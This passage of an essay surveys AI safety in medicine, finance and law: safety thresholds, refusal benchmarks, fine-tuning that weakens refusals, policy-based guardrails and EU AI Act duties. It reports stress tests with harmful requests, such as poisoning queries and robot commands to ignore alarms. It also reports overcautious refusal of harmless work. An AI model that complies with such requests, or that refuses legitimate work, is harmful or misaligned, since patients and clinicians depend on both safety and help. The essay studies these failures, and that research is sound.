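The essay is mainly about misuse. It makes an exception for content that is harmful however it is used. It also sets aside people's overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where it accepts that studying the model makes sense. That is a large exclusion for hospitals, because advising someone with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to wait a day is wrong in any setting where a chatbot might do it.

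O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements don't help. This is hard to dispute but doesn't settle where a particular measure should go. Narayanan and Kapoor's example suggests deciding this by whether the model has the information it needs to tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

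### Thresholds from safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which is using the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing its meaning. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and write mainly about military uses of AI.

To a safety engineer, a system is safe if it keeps the risk of harm to people, the environment and important assets tolerable in a particular use. AI companies often use "safety" to mean how well a model follows human intentions, or how dangerous its abilities are. Khlaaf and Myers West object to a similar change in the meaning of "safety case". Traditionally, a safety case gives evidence that a system meets a threshold somebody has already set, but they say Google DeepMind's safety framework uses it to set the threshold.

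They trace such thresholds to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. The last column below applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Failures when needed | Clean trials needed to show it |
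|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The evidence also has to match the use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a general model's scores on puzzles can't show that it is fit to gather intelligence or select targets.

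They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. The UN's driving rules do compare a car with a competent and careful human, and the FDA has suggested comparing a device with a median clinician. A human standard is easier to explain to the public, but it could allow a system that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor even if it occasionally makes one that no doctor would.

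The argument is strongest for reactors, aircraft and weapons, where strict thresholds already existed. It is weaker for many of the specialist models that general ones are replacing. The clinicians behind the pneumonia rules set a survival standard, but nobody seems to have set a maximum rate of missed crises for Woebot, so a therapy company that moves to a general model may have no such limit to give up.

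### Whether general safety training covers medicine, finance and law

Developers train general models to refuse many kinds of harmful request. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* that people often assume this training makes a model safe to deploy. If the training also covers a profession's hazards, a company in that field has less safety work of its own to do.

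*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. It collected 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, such as asking how a doctor could alter a patient's record to hide a diagnostic error, and used half of them for testing. A language model graded each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On the test requests with more medical jargon, the medical models averaged between 1.90 and 2.98. They complied more readily than general models that had received safety training.

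This comparison mostly measures the effect of safety training rather than specialisation. As far as the team knew, neither the medical models nor the versions of Llama they were built from had received safety training. When the team trained three medical models on examples of safe refusals, the models became much safer and kept their medical performance. Examples about everyday harms also improved their answers to medical requests, so some safety training carries over from one field to another.

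*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to finance and law, with 2,635 harmful requests and 19 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the general models, and several specialist models for law and finance did worst. But some general models with published parameters also gave weak refusals that still helped the user. A fairly small Llama Guard model, which Meta trained to recognise harmful content, came close to GPT-4o. Safety training again seems to have mattered more than whether a model was general. Hui and colleagues concluded that these fields need stronger safeguards, even though the best general models met basic expectations.

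### What medical training does to refusals

Companies usually turn a general model into a specialist one by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from one field. This can weaken the model's safety training, even if the new examples are harmless.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical queries in ten categories, including overdoses and covert poisoning. About 40% of the queries have a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. The table gives the share of queries that produced an unsafe answer.

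| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general version | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "Medical-Finetuned" version | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Aloe medical version | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraMedical version | 61.2% |

The three medical versions of Llama are the same size, so their differences in safety probably come from how their developers trained them. One became only slightly less safe than the general version, while another gave unsafe answers to most of the queries. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical version will refuse the same requests as the general model it is named after.

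GPT-5.3 gave only about two unsafe answers, which is good evidence for relying on general safety training. But GPT-5.5 gave about 45, so a hospital that upgraded to it would have had to check its safety again. If we treat a refusal as a safety function, GPT-5.3 performed in the SIL 2 range on this test and GPT-5.5 in the SIL 1 range. By Khlaaf and Myers West's standard, that comparison means little until someone decides which level a particular use requires.

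The averages also obscure large differences between categories. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of the queries that presented chemical or biological weapons as a medical subject. This category, one of ten, accounted for 83 of its roughly 96 unsafe answers. The grader was an OpenAI model and could have favoured OpenAI's models, although human experts checked a sample.

### A robot test with the opposite result

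In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), Nakao and Takemoto gave 72 models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for models with published parameters. Newer models did better, which supports the view that general safety training is improving.

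Medical training made no consistent difference to safety. The medical model was safer than its general counterpart in seven of 14 pairs, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts in this comparison, although one of them did very badly on MedHarm.

The two tests start from very different levels of safety, which may explain part of the conflict. The general Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly everything on MedHarm, so medical training could do a lot of damage. In the robot test, every Llama model violated medical ethics in more than 60% of cases, so there was less safety to lose. If so, the more worrying finding is that general models' refusals, which worked well for written questions, didn't carry over to robot commands.

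The robot test also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Models refused plausible instructions less often than openly destructive ones. One instruction was to increase a patient's oxygen immediately, which could be good care if it came from the patient's nurse but dangerous if it came from a visitor. The model can't reliably tell who is speaking, but a hospital could put a permission check between the model and the machine, and keep the check when it changes the model.

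Writing a warning into the model's instructions did much less. When Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly for the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, which would make the robot useless.

Researchers are still working on both problems. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) describes extra training for four models whose general safety training did not stop them from accepting a dangerous healthcare request. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (November 2026) presents a method for choosing medical training examples that is meant to protect safety. Its tests include 466 patient questions covering risks such as overconfident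 diagnosis and dangerous advice.

Refusals are only a small part of medical safety, and most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A model could refuse every query in MedHarm and still fail to recommend an urgent blood test. General safety training may therefore replace much of the specialist training that teaches a medical model to refuse, but a hospital still needs its own tests for missing advice.

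### Guardrails that read a written policy

A company can also use a separate model to check requests or answers. Li and colleagues tested four such guardrails on the MedHarm queries and on 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries but also 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46.0% of the harmful queries and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

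Suppose clinicians ask 100,000 questions and 100 of them are harmful. Llama Guard would catch about 99 of the harmful questions but also block nearly 7,400 legitimate ones. OpenAI's tool would catch 46 and block about 200 legitimate ones. Blocking also gives people no help, and someone who asks about an overdose may need an emergency number more than a refusal. Putting Llama Guard in front of the general Llama cut its score for safe, useful guidance on the harmful queries from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100.

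Developers usually train a guardrail on labelled examples, so a change in the rules can mean new examples and another round of training. A newer kind reads its rules as ordinary text each time it runs:

1. The company writes a policy, for example that the assistant may explain a medicine's side effects but may not change a patient's dose.
2. The guardrail receives the policy together with a request or an answer.
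3. It reasons about whether the text breaks the policy and outputs a label.
4. Other software allows the text, blocks it or sends it to a person.

The company can change the rules by editing the policy. It can also keep the policy and the guardrail when it replaces the main model, much as a carmaker can keep an independent checker when it retrains the network that drives the car.

OpenAI released two guardrails of this kind in October 2025, both built on its smaller open models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the much larger GPT-5. In OpenAI's internal test, a guardrail had to apply several policies to each text, and its answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

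| Model | All policies correct | F1 on ToxicChat, a public test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 76.7% |

The score of 46.3% is low partly because the test is strict and requires a model to get every policy right. With five policies, a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). The result shows that a small specialist can still match a much larger general model at a narrow task. However, GPT-5 was slightly better on ToxicChat. These are also OpenAI's own tests of general content, so a hospital would have to test the guardrail on its own policy.

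OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its new guardrails. The guardrails are also slow and expensive to run. On its own platform, OpenAI uses faster classifiers to choose what a similar internal model should check, and sometimes shows the user the answer before that check is finished. That delay may be acceptable for an online argument, but it is poorly suited to a robot about to change a patient's oxygen.

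### The same policy in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tests whether such guardrails apply a policy consistently. The team wrote 30 questions about asylum in English and translated them into Farsi. Three general models answered all 60, and three guardrails scored the answers under the same policy, once in English and once in Farsi.

The table shows how often the language of the policy changed the result. For FlowJudge and Glider, the team counted a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. GPT-5-nano gave only a pass or a fail, so the team counted any change and averaged over three runs.

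| Guardrail | Answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers by GPT-4o | Answers by Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% | 13% | 21% |
| Glider | 36% | 40% | 53% |

Every figure should be zero, because the two policies mean the same thing. FlowJudge looks best, but it gave generous scores in both languages, so its consistency may only reflect leniency. One bilingual researcher supplied all the human ratings, and the sample is small.

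Glider was less consistent on Mistral Small's answers than on Gemini's, although the policies and questions were identical. A company that replaces its main model but keeps the guardrail can reuse the text of its policy, but it has to measure the guardrail's errors again on the new model's answers.

The test also shows why a field needs its own policy. Advising a political refugee to contact their country's embassy can expose them to persecution, but the advice looks harmless under a general safety policy. Even a good policy can't supply missing facts. The models gave conflicting deadlines for appealing against an asylum decision in Italy, and a guardrail with no way to look up the law still approved an answer as factual.

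### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, regulates both models and their uses. Developers of general models have had to meet obligations under it since 2 August 2025. If a model could cause harm on a very large scale, its developer must also evaluate it, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

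The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, including some in employment, education and access to essential services. Under *Article 25*, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A software company could do this by selling a general assistant as a tool for ranking job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider no longer has those duties but generally has to cooperate and supply information. The FDA's proposed master file, by contrast, would be voluntary.

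Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new general model. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That is a poor measure of safety, because Han and colleagues used only 900 to 1,800 examples to greatly change how medical models responded to harmful requests.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

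- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover

The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 25 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The company with the recruitment tool therefore doesn't have these duties in December 2026. The amendment left the duties on general models in place (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). It also moved most AI in machinery to the separate machinery law, where the Commission has to rebuild the high-risk requirements (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

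The Act shares a weakness with US device law in relying heavily on the purpose a company declares. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European research centre CERRE, warns that the purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to determine. Under the amendment, an AI system in a product has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. If a lift manufacturer adds an assistant to guide technicians through repairs, but declares that it is only for user assistance, the assistant may escape the high-risk rules even though a wrong instruction could injure someone.

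The same amendment takes a different approach to AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from supplying a system if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks adequate safeguards, even if it never intended that use. The safeguards it suggests include refusal training in the model, filters around it and monitoring for abuse. The high-risk rules have no similar test for a general chatbot, even if it is foreseeable that people will ask it about chest pain.
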